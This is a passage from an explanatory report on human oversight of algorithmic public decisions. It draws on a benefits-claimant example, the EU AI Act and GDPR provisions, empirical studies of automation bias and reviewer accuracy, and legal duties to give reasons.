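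Three more are about the overseers themselves, namely that they know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. The remaining seven concern how people and systems work together:

- automation does not influence human judgment
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system
- overseers have the authority to decide
- they have suitable means of overriding the system
- people and machines work better in combination
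- transparency and explanations improve oversight
- oversight can make up for a system's defects

Several of these failed at once in Poland's employment service. According to the Supervisor's report, the service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally able to override the category, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so in some offices advisers had no causal power in practice.

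The assumptions are wrong only when treated as general rules, and some of them hold in a well-run office. The report recommends giving the overseer explanations, although it lists the belief that they improve oversight as an error. It argues that explanations clarify a system's routine behaviour but may not expose its limits in unusual cases, and that a neat explanation can make a wrong result more convincing.

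### Across many decisions

A caseworker who notices Marta's duplicated wages can save her supplement. But if people who recently changed jobs make up 5% of claimants and 30% of suspensions, only somebody who sees the totals will notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three layers of oversight. In the *real-time* layer, people correct single outputs. In the *systemic* layer, developers and analysts watch for patterns and can retrain the system or redesign the work around it. In the *compliance* layer, officers enforce laws and contracts. In the benefits office, an analyst could correct how the software matches employers' reports, and a compliance officer could insist that the office stop using the scores until then.

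These layers depend on each other for information. If caseworkers fix each duplicated wage without telling anyone, the analyst sees a high override rate but not the reason. Overseers can also leave the work to one another. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, writing down everyone's tasks revealed this risk between two people who were both officially responsible.

Most offices cannot re-examine every decision, so they review a sample. The Supervisor's report notes that this review comes after the decisions have taken effect, and that it doesn't help claimants outside the sample unless the office looks for similar cases. A small sample can also miss a small group. If recent job changers account for 2% of decisions, a random sample of 100 will contain about two of them. The report suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

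The office should also watch its reviewers. At airports, a technique called threat image projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners then learn whether they caught them. A benefits office could similarly add invented files with known mistakes to the caseworkers' queue. It would learn much more about their attention than it could from an override rate, and no real claimant would lose money. The office could also follow the four-eyes principle and have a second person check each important decision. This works best if the two caseworkers judge the file separately, since someone who sees a colleague's signature may trust it too readily.

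Human review can also loosen as evidence accumulates. Suppose a caseworker must approve each of the first 100 suspensions that new software recommends. The next 400 take effect at once, and a caseworker reviews each of them afterwards. After that, a caseworker checks only a weekly sample. In Baum and Laux's terms, the caseworker begins as a gate and becomes an asynchronous switch.

This sensibly puts the most careful review where people know least about how the system behaves. But a count of cases is limited evidence. Software that makes a serious mistake in 3% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of handling 100 cases without one. By the same reasoning, 500 cases without a serious mistake rule out only error rates above roughly 0.6%. In an office that suspends 50,000 payments a year, an error rate of 0.6% would affect 300 households. The count is also weak evidence about later versions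 of the software, so it would make sense to restart it after a major update.

### After a complaint

The official who handles Marta's complaint is the only person in the process who hears her side. That official sees the file, her letter and her payslips. The official can restore the supplement and pay what she missed, but usually can't change the software.

EU law gives some people a right to such a review. Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees human intervention on request only where the organisation relies on a contract or consent. The office relies on a statute instead, so Marta would depend on the safeguards in that statute. Article 22C of the UK GDPR has no such limit. It also entitles people to information about the decision. Without that information, few would know they could request human intervention.

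Both laws provide for intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for using the data. The reviewer is therefore normally one of the organisation's own staff, unlike a judge who hears an appeal. The joint guidelines of 2018 set the same standard for this reviewer as for someone who takes part in the original decision, and the review should also cover anything the affected person adds. Neither article suspends the decision while the person waits. The GDPR generally allows an organisation a month to respond to a request, which is a long time for someone on low wages to go without a supplement.

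The order in which the official reads the material may also matter. Somebody who starts with a high score tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues report a suggestion that overseers should form their own judgment before seeing the system's output. This is easy to arrange for a complaint, because the official can read Marta's letter and payslips first.

Review on request helps only the people who ask for it. If the software wrongly suspends 1,000 claimants and 50 complain, the office may correct those 50 mistakes and leave the other 950 in place. The Supervisor's report recommends treating complaints as information about the system, and telling the people who complained what changed as a result. In Marta's case, the office would search for every other claimant whose wages two employers had reported.

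### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act turns parts of this into legal duties for high-risk systems. The text of *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, is mainly about how the supplier, or provider, designs the system. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider has to build in suitable measures, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to do five things:

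- *Understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation.* This includes noticing anomalies, such as a sudden jump in suspensions after an employer changes its payroll software. A caseworker who sees only single files would probably miss it.
- *Remain aware of automation bias.* Being aware of a bias is not the same as resisting it. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the article picks out one bias from the many that affect overseers.
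- *Interpret the output correctly.* A score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of an overpayment, or only that Marta's risk is higher than that of 80% of claimants. Those are very different grounds for stopping someone's money. The article doesn't mention understanding the *input*, where Marta's mistake lies.
- *Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.* The power has to exist "in any particular situation", but nothing in this article makes an employer welcome its use.
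- *Intervene in its operation or stop it*, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. In a benefits office, the safe state would presumably be one in which payments continue.

Sterz and colleagues map these abilities onto causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They find almost no equivalent of fitting intentions, since the Act regulates what people do and not what they want. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers may drop this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

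Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Marta's office would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to follow the provider's instructions and make sure any input data under its control is relevant and representative. If it had reason to think the system posed a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It would have to tell claimants that it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them, and Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. It would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That minimum could be too short for a claimant whose appeal takes a year.

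*Article 27* requires some deployers to assess, before they use a high-risk system, how it could affect fundamental rights. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. It does not cover an ordinary employer that scores job applicants. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum for public bodies, so national authorities may demand a more rigorous assessment.

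These duties do not yet apply to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and public benefits. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. That law, which is separate from the proposed changes to Article 22, came into force on 27 July 2026.

Under the Act's original wording, in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*, high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the deadline have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus moved that cut-off to match the new deadline, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. An employer could therefore install a recruitment system in November 2027 and never have to meet these requirements unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities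 have to comply even without a redesign, but the original wording gave them until 2 August 2030. If Marta's office already uses its software, she may have to wait until then for the protection of Article 14.

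## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The caseworker who reviews the suspension of Marta's supplement may notice the mistake and stop it, but will sometimes also stop a suspension that was right. Review therefore removes some mistakes and adds others, and whether it helps depends on how often each happens.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of the wrong ones that the caseworker overrides, and *f* the share of the right ones that the caseworker overrides. Review lowers the total number of mistakes only if

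*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the caseworker overrides 30% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. The table shows the results of reviewing 1,000 recommended suspensions, first with software that is wrong in 20% of cases and then with software that is wrong in 2%.

| | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong suspensions the caseworker stops | 60 | 6 |
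| Right suspensions the caseworker stops | 40 | 49 |
| Mistakes after review | 180 | 63 |

The caseworker is equally good in both columns, but the better software leaves fewer mistakes to catch and more right recommendations to override by mistake. As a result, review now adds 43 mistakes on balance instead of removing 20. Even catching all 20 wrong suspensions wouldn't make up for the 49 new mistakes. At these values of *d* and *f*, review stops helping once *e* falls below about 14%. With the better software, a caseworker who catches 30% of the mistakes would have to override fewer than 1 in 160 of the right recommendations to reduce the total number of mistakes.

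The override rate would not show this difference. It is 10% in the first case, where 60 of the 100 overrides are right, and 5.5% in the second, where only 6 of the 55 are right.

So far, every mistake has counted the same. But Marta can lose her flat because of a wrong suspension, while a wrong override means that the office keeps overpaying someone and may get the money back later. If a wrong suspension is *w* times as bad as a wrong override, review is worthwhile when *w* × *d* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). With the better software, the caseworker prevents six wrong suspensions but lets 49 overpayments continue. Review is then worthwhile if a wrong suspension is more than about eight times as bad as a continued overpayment, which many people would accept. An office that defends human review on this ground should be willing to state the value of *w* it assumes.

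The formula compares human review with software that decides alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the office may care more about whether a caseworker does better with the software than without it. With many systems, caseworkers do better than they would unaided, but no better than the software would alone.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers *d*. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, uses a definition from that work that covers two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation, as Marta's caseworker would by suspending her despite the duplicated wages. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Caseworkers who review only flagged files have no chance to correct omission errors.

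Wrong suggestions from a machine can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms. Beside each image was a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had invented. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so they resisted bad advice more than twice as often but still got most of those cases wrong. A real product might make fewer mistakes or more obvious ones.

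Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians diagnose torn ligaments from knee scans with and without AI assistance. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with assistance. This is a share of their errors, so they may still have made few, and fewer with the AI than without it.

*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians chose psychiatric treatments for fictitious patients. Clinicians who saw a system's recommendations did about as well overall as those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the system alone. When the recommendation was wrong, meaning that a panel of experts disagreed with it, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who decided unaided. The harm from bad recommendations seems to have offset the benefit of good ones.

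The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises *f*. People seem to forgive a colleague's mistakes more readily than a program's. Barot cites forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts instead, even when those were wrong up to twice as often.

Reviewers can also reject advice selectively. Green reports that American judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. A judge may sincerely regard each override as attention to the individual, and only a comparison across many cases shows that the overrides mostly hurt one group.

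De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, such as an engine fault, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. A benefits office does both kinds of task. Caseworkers may distrust Marta's risk score, which is a kind of forecast, but accept the computer's answer on whether she has one job or two, which is a matter of fact.

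### Hundreds of experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many studies into an average. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks as different as diagnosis and spotting fake reviews, it expresses each result as *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small and about 0.5 is medium.

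People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) for tasks in which people chose between set options, as caseworkers do. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and if the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One team of researchers had run the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

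| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People therefore added a net four mistakes per 100 answers in the first task and removed a net 17 in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would give them a high *d* and a low *f*. If so, offices tend to buy software for the tasks on which review is least likely to help, because they buy it when it is better than their staff.

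These experiments used systems that are now old, most of which did not generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure looks worse than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. It also rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

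The newer analysis is more relevant to a language model that reads a claimant's letters and drafts a decision. It excludes simple predictive models, so the older analysis is more relevant to Marta's risk score. Neither average can predict what will happen in a particular office, because results varied much more between experiments than chance would explain.

### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

Most of these experiments involved people who had nothing at stake, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial in a working court. At a first hearing, a judge chooses between cash bail, which the arrested person must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. Another formula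 turns the scores into a recommendation.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. Judges saw the tool's recommendation in a randomly selected group of these cases. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they did not see it and about 25% when they did, so the tool had some influence. When judge and tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Among the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the tool would have required cash bail in 195 where the judge did not, and the judge required it in 89 where the tool would not have.

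A decision counted as a mistake if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone on a signature bond who then missed court or was arrested again. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. But because the two groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If judges gave signature bonds to fewer such people in one group, they must have required unnecessary bail from more of them. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate exactly.

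Seeing the tool's recommendation made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy, and it wasn't clear that they were right when they overrode it. But following the tool automatically would have been worse than letting the judges decide. It would have required unnecessary cash bail from more people and been less accurate overall on new violent crime.

It also contrasts with the simulation from New York, in which a program outperformed judges. The New York program was trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Wisconsin tool adds up a few facts and applies a local policy on how much risk to tolerate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the same facts. It too was harsher than the judges, but that is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger.

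In the trial, the comparison between the judges and the tool depended on how the two kinds of mistake were weighted. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judges if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly lenient release. For violent crime, it favoured them even if unnecessary bail was only 0.35 times as bad. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the evidence never favoured the tool. They had analysed only about 40% of the trial's cases, and treated the results as an illustration of their method. But the lack of improvement isn't unusual. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

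### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 based on public records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

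The county later discovered that the live system had misread some of its inputs, often recording a zero where the family had a history, so many families had received the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have planted such mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and studied what workers had done, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers overrode 43% of the tool's mistaken marks for mandatory investigation, a respectable share given that they had to ask a supervisor each time. But they also overrode 34% of all such marks, so they distinguished mistaken marks from sound ones only moderately well. Some overrides of the remaining marks may also have been right, because the score measured only part of what workers had to consider.

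Workers did much better with scores that were too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The home visits supported their choices. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The workers had heard the call and could still open the original records, where the family's history was correct. They had time to look, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers who started later might not have the same independent skill. The tool also showed no explanation of its score. An explanation might have exposed the faulty inputs, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

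The hotline study suggests that a caseworker with access to Marta's payslips and enough time would have a fair chance of noticing the duplicated wages. It is weaker evidence about cases in which the data is right but the software still misjudges the person, because the researchers counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what a working tool would have shown.

The study also found no sign that workers' overrides had widened the gap between Black and white children. In Kentucky bail decisions, by contrast, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. Both patterns contributed to a wider racial gap in detention.

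### Unfair advice and large errors

A caseworker can check a payslip but can't easily see discrimination in a single file. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased system. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that participants were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that participants added some bias of their own. An earlier account of the study from EU Policy Lab (2024) emphasised that participants largely ignored the advice.

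These findings are compatible, and together they are discouraging. If reviewers override wrong and right recommendations equally often, *d* equals *f*, and review reduces mistakes only when more than half of the recommendations are wrong. The study doesn't quite show that reviewers do this, since even a biased system gives many sound recommendations. But reviewers who override a biased system no more often than a fair one are a poor safeguard against bias, however independent they are.

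People may also miss the errors that matter most. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how other people had done in a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers chose cases in which both gave almost the same estimate. The students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct large errors, they changed the numbers less.

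The participants were students who saw only a short profile, and an official with a full file might do better. Still, the experiment suggests that the promise of human review can make people more willing to use a system without making it safer.

### What might improve review

Few of the many popular remedies have been measured well. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that they mostly recommended remedies without assessing how well those worked. It adds that there are individual experiments its method would not capture.

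One such remedy is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. A study that Barot describes may explain why. Doctors in the study followed good and bad advice alike, whether they thought it came from a person or a machine, perhaps because they had not yet formed their own view. The disadvantage is that the caseworker must first do the whole job without the software, which is impossible in 72 seconds, and the office may have bought the software to avoid that work.

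Another idea is to withhold some recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues used new crimes as the outcome and calculated that a recommendation would have helped only in Wisconsin cases with several high scores. Showing it in those cases alone would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation from January 2026, used a second model to hide advice that was likely to be wrong. This helped when the person was better at the task than the machine, but showing all the advice worked best when the machine was better.

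Barot cites research finding that people under time pressure tend to stay close to the system's suggestion, so giving reviewers more time should help. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on choosing job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the system's output. But more time is useful only if the reviewer has something to verify, so Marta's caseworker would gain little from an extra hour if she had only a score to look at.

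Training helps less than its popularity suggests. Green reports that it reduces some forms of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. Warnings don't reliably help either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. The written warnings that Wisconsin requires on risk reports to judges may therefore be a weak safeguard.

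The evidence on explanations has shifted a little. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. That gain is measured against people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help anyone catch the AI's mistakes. The studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its errors. An explanation of Marta's score would probably help if it listed both wage records side by side, and might do harm if it read only "undeclared income".

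Planted errors are useful mainly for measurement. If an office adds 50 files with known mistakes to a caseworker's queue and the caseworker overrides 15 of the recommendations, *d* is about 0.3, though chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.45. Adding files known to be right would give *f*, and the office could then apply the formula to its own staff. Planted errors might also keep caseworkers alert if they learn afterwards what they missed, but they may raise *f* by teaching people to expect mistakes everywhere.

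Reviewers also have to be able to keep doing the work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked a learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and they valued a feature for sharing examples with each other. Neither feature removed their doubt about whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no screen design can fix this if overseers never learn what their interventions changed. The study was small and did not measure how many mistakes the tutors caught.

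The most promising change may be to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. In most experiments, the AI makes a complete decision and the person then makes the same decision again. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments before mid-2023 that divided the task, and these showed a small gain that could have been chance. By 2026 there were more, and dividing the work was associated with better results, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. The analysis can't show that the division caused the improvement. In the benefits office, the software could search for discrepancies between records and the caseworker could phone employers to find out what explains them, instead of guessing whether a score of 80 should have been 60.

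### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world to see whether governments had evidence that human oversight works before they made it a legal safeguard. Twenty of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that people can carry out the role they are given. When the policies do mention research, they usually cite it to warn that people rely too much on algorithms.

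Green reads the research as showing that none of the approaches works reliably. At least on paper, an office can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by having a person sign each one. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. For example, police in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Rules that require meaningful human involvement don't solve this, because overrides are often wrong, explanations don't reliably help, and people give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, often without noticing.

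Green's second objection is that oversight makes people accept bad systems. An agency can praise an algorithm as better than its staff, then answer criticism by saying that staff check it. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief cited "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green finds a similar contradiction in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence because the score had not changed it, but a judge has no use for a score that is never allowed to change a sentence.

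Green would replace this with *institutional oversight*, under which an agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be forbidden. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In between, people decide, and the algorithm may assist them only if research shows that it improves their decisions. The agency would test this on lay people first and then on its own staff, and would keep monitoring afterwards.

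In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Green bases this on a law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

In Marta's office, the program that calculates the supplement would probably qualify for a leading role, but the risk score would qualify only if the office could show that caseworkers made better suspension decisions with it than without it.

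The law professor Talia Gillis, in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), points out that regulators who require a human decision still tend to test the algorithm by itself. Gillis and two co-authors used a formal model to show that this can mislead, because removing a characteristic such as sex from an algorithm can increase inequality in the final decisions if the person making them is biased. Gillis leaves open whether a person should decide, and asks only that regulators test the person and the algorithm together.

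*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is harsher. It compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the vague environmental claims companies make in greenwashing, and cites both Green and the 2024 meta-analysis. But it overstates Green's view when it reports that there is "no empirical evidence" of improvement. Green makes a claim only about most of the evidence, and mentions the Allegheny workers as an exception. The meta-analysis also found that people usually do better with AI than without it.

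The Allegheny study is the strongest evidence against Green's first objection, because those workers could open the original records, while many participants in other studies had no access to facts the algorithm lacked. Some newer rules also require more than the policies Green surveyed, including trained reviewers with real authority. This addresses part of the criticism, but a rule can require competence and authority without anyone checking whether *d* × *e* exceeds *f* × (1 − *e*).

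Institutional oversight also has weaknesses. A test before adoption measures average performance at one moment, so it can miss errors that start when an employer changes its payroll software the following month. Monitoring would catch those errors eventually, but probably after several claimants had lost their money. An elected council may be quick to approve a system meant to catch benefit fraud, since people on low wages are rarely its most influential voters. Under institutional oversight, as under the proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision, a claimant whose payment has stopped still needs someone who can restore it. Green doesn't propose removing that role, but wants evidence of how often the people in it make the right decision.

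## What must the affected person be able to understand?

Whoever can restore Marta's supplement will want to know what was wrong with the suspension, and she can't tell them unless she knows what the office relied on. The office could give her a model-level explanation, which describes how the system works across all cases, or a decision-level explanation, which gives the reasons for the system's result in her case.

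Suppose Marta's risk score came from a short formula. It adds 10 points for each change of address in the past year, 10 for a new employer, and 1 for every 2% by which employer-reported wages exceed the wages the claimant declared. The office suspends anyone who scores above 50. Marta moved twice and changed jobs, which makes 30 points. Two employers reported the same wages, so the reported total is double what she declared, which adds 50 points and brings her score to 80.

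The office could give Marta a complete explanation of the model by publishing this formula, but she still wouldn't know the one input that decided her case. She knows that she moved, changed jobs and declared her wages correctly, so she would calculate a score of 30 and conclude that the office had confused her with somebody else.

Or the office could write to tell her that employers had reported twice the wages she declared for April. She could answer with a payslip, without knowing that a formula existed. But she would never learn that the formula counts moving house against people. She might well have objected to that, because she had moved to get away from a violent partner.

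A formula that a program learned from old cases is too complex to state briefly. Its developers may be unable to describe in words how it treats claimants in general, though there are methods for estimating which inputs mattered most in a single case.

### Who is asking

Marta isn't the only person who needs to understand the suspension, and the others need different things.

| Reader | Question | What would answer it |
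|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Why did I lose my money, and what can I do about it? | The rule and the facts the office relied on, the records behind them, and how to appeal |
| Caseworker | Should I follow this recommendation? | The conflicting records, what the score leaves out, and where the system is known to fail |
| Court | Did the office have the legal power to do this? | The legal basis, the findings of fact, the part the score played, and a record from the time |
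| Auditor | Does the system work properly across all claimants? | The formula, the data it learned from, its versions, and error rates for different groups |

The auditor's file would be too long to help Marta, and an auditor would learn almost nothing from her letter. People also need their explanations at different times. The caseworker needs one before deciding, and Marta needs hers before the appeal deadline. A court may ask for one a year later, when the office has already replaced the formula, so the office has to keep the version of the formula and the data it used.

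### Reasons from officials

Public authorities had to give people reasons long before they had software. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop someone's welfare payments without first giving notice of the reasons and a hearing. The official who decided also had to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. A French law of 1979 requires officials who make certain unfavourable decisions to give the legal and factual grounds in writing. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts do so where fairness demands it. In *South Bucks v Porter*, a 2004 planning case, the House of Lords held that reasons can be brief but must let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did on the main points in dispute.

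All of these are duties to explain single decisions. Nobody expected an official to describe how officials think in general.

Germany has the same duty, but an authority need not give reasons for a decision issued with the help of automatic equipment if the circumstances of the case don't call for them. This exception now looks unfortunate. It is reasonable for a routine fee notice. A suspended benefit surely does call for reasons, but the authority is the first to judge whether they are needed.

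Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, applied the older duty to software in 2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to schools across the country. Some had to move far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted, and nobody could tell them why. In April the court held that an algorithm used in this way is an administrative rule in mathematical form, so people must be able to know it fully, including who wrote it, how it reaches a decision, what it prioritizes and which data it uses. The ministry must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can read it.

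In December 2019 the court added that a person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It gave little weight to commercial confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

Requiring that a formula be translated back into a legal rule works for an algorithm like the ministry's, because somebody wrote its rules to carry out a policy. It would also work for the program that calculates Marta's supplement. Her risk score is harder, because its formula was never based on a legal rule.

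In 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). It did so because of the law's safeguards. The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely only on the algorithm when deciding the appeal. If the authority can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone.

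The Council added its own condition that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the affected person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. The authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This is narrower than a ban on machine learning. If Marta's office trained its formula once, tested it and then froze it, the formula would no longer be revising itself, and the ban would arguably not apply. The office would still have a duty to explain the formula in detail, though, and might not be able to meet it if the formula had dozens of interacting inputs. For example, the French decree of 2017 requires an authority to disclose, on request, the data it used and where the data came from, the operations the algorithm performed, and the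 parameters and any weights as applied to the person affected.

### Did the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

Companies never had a comparable general duty to give reasons. The GDPR, which covers both companies and authorities, requires anyone who makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require this when the organisation obtains the data, and Article 15(1)(h) requires it when the person asks. In 2016 the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create a "right to explanation".

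Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no right to explanation. They distinguished explanations of *system functionality*, such as a decision tree or a list of criteria, from explanations of *specific decisions*, such as the weight each factor had in one person's case. They noted that a company can explain only functionality before it makes a decision, because there is no result yet to explain.

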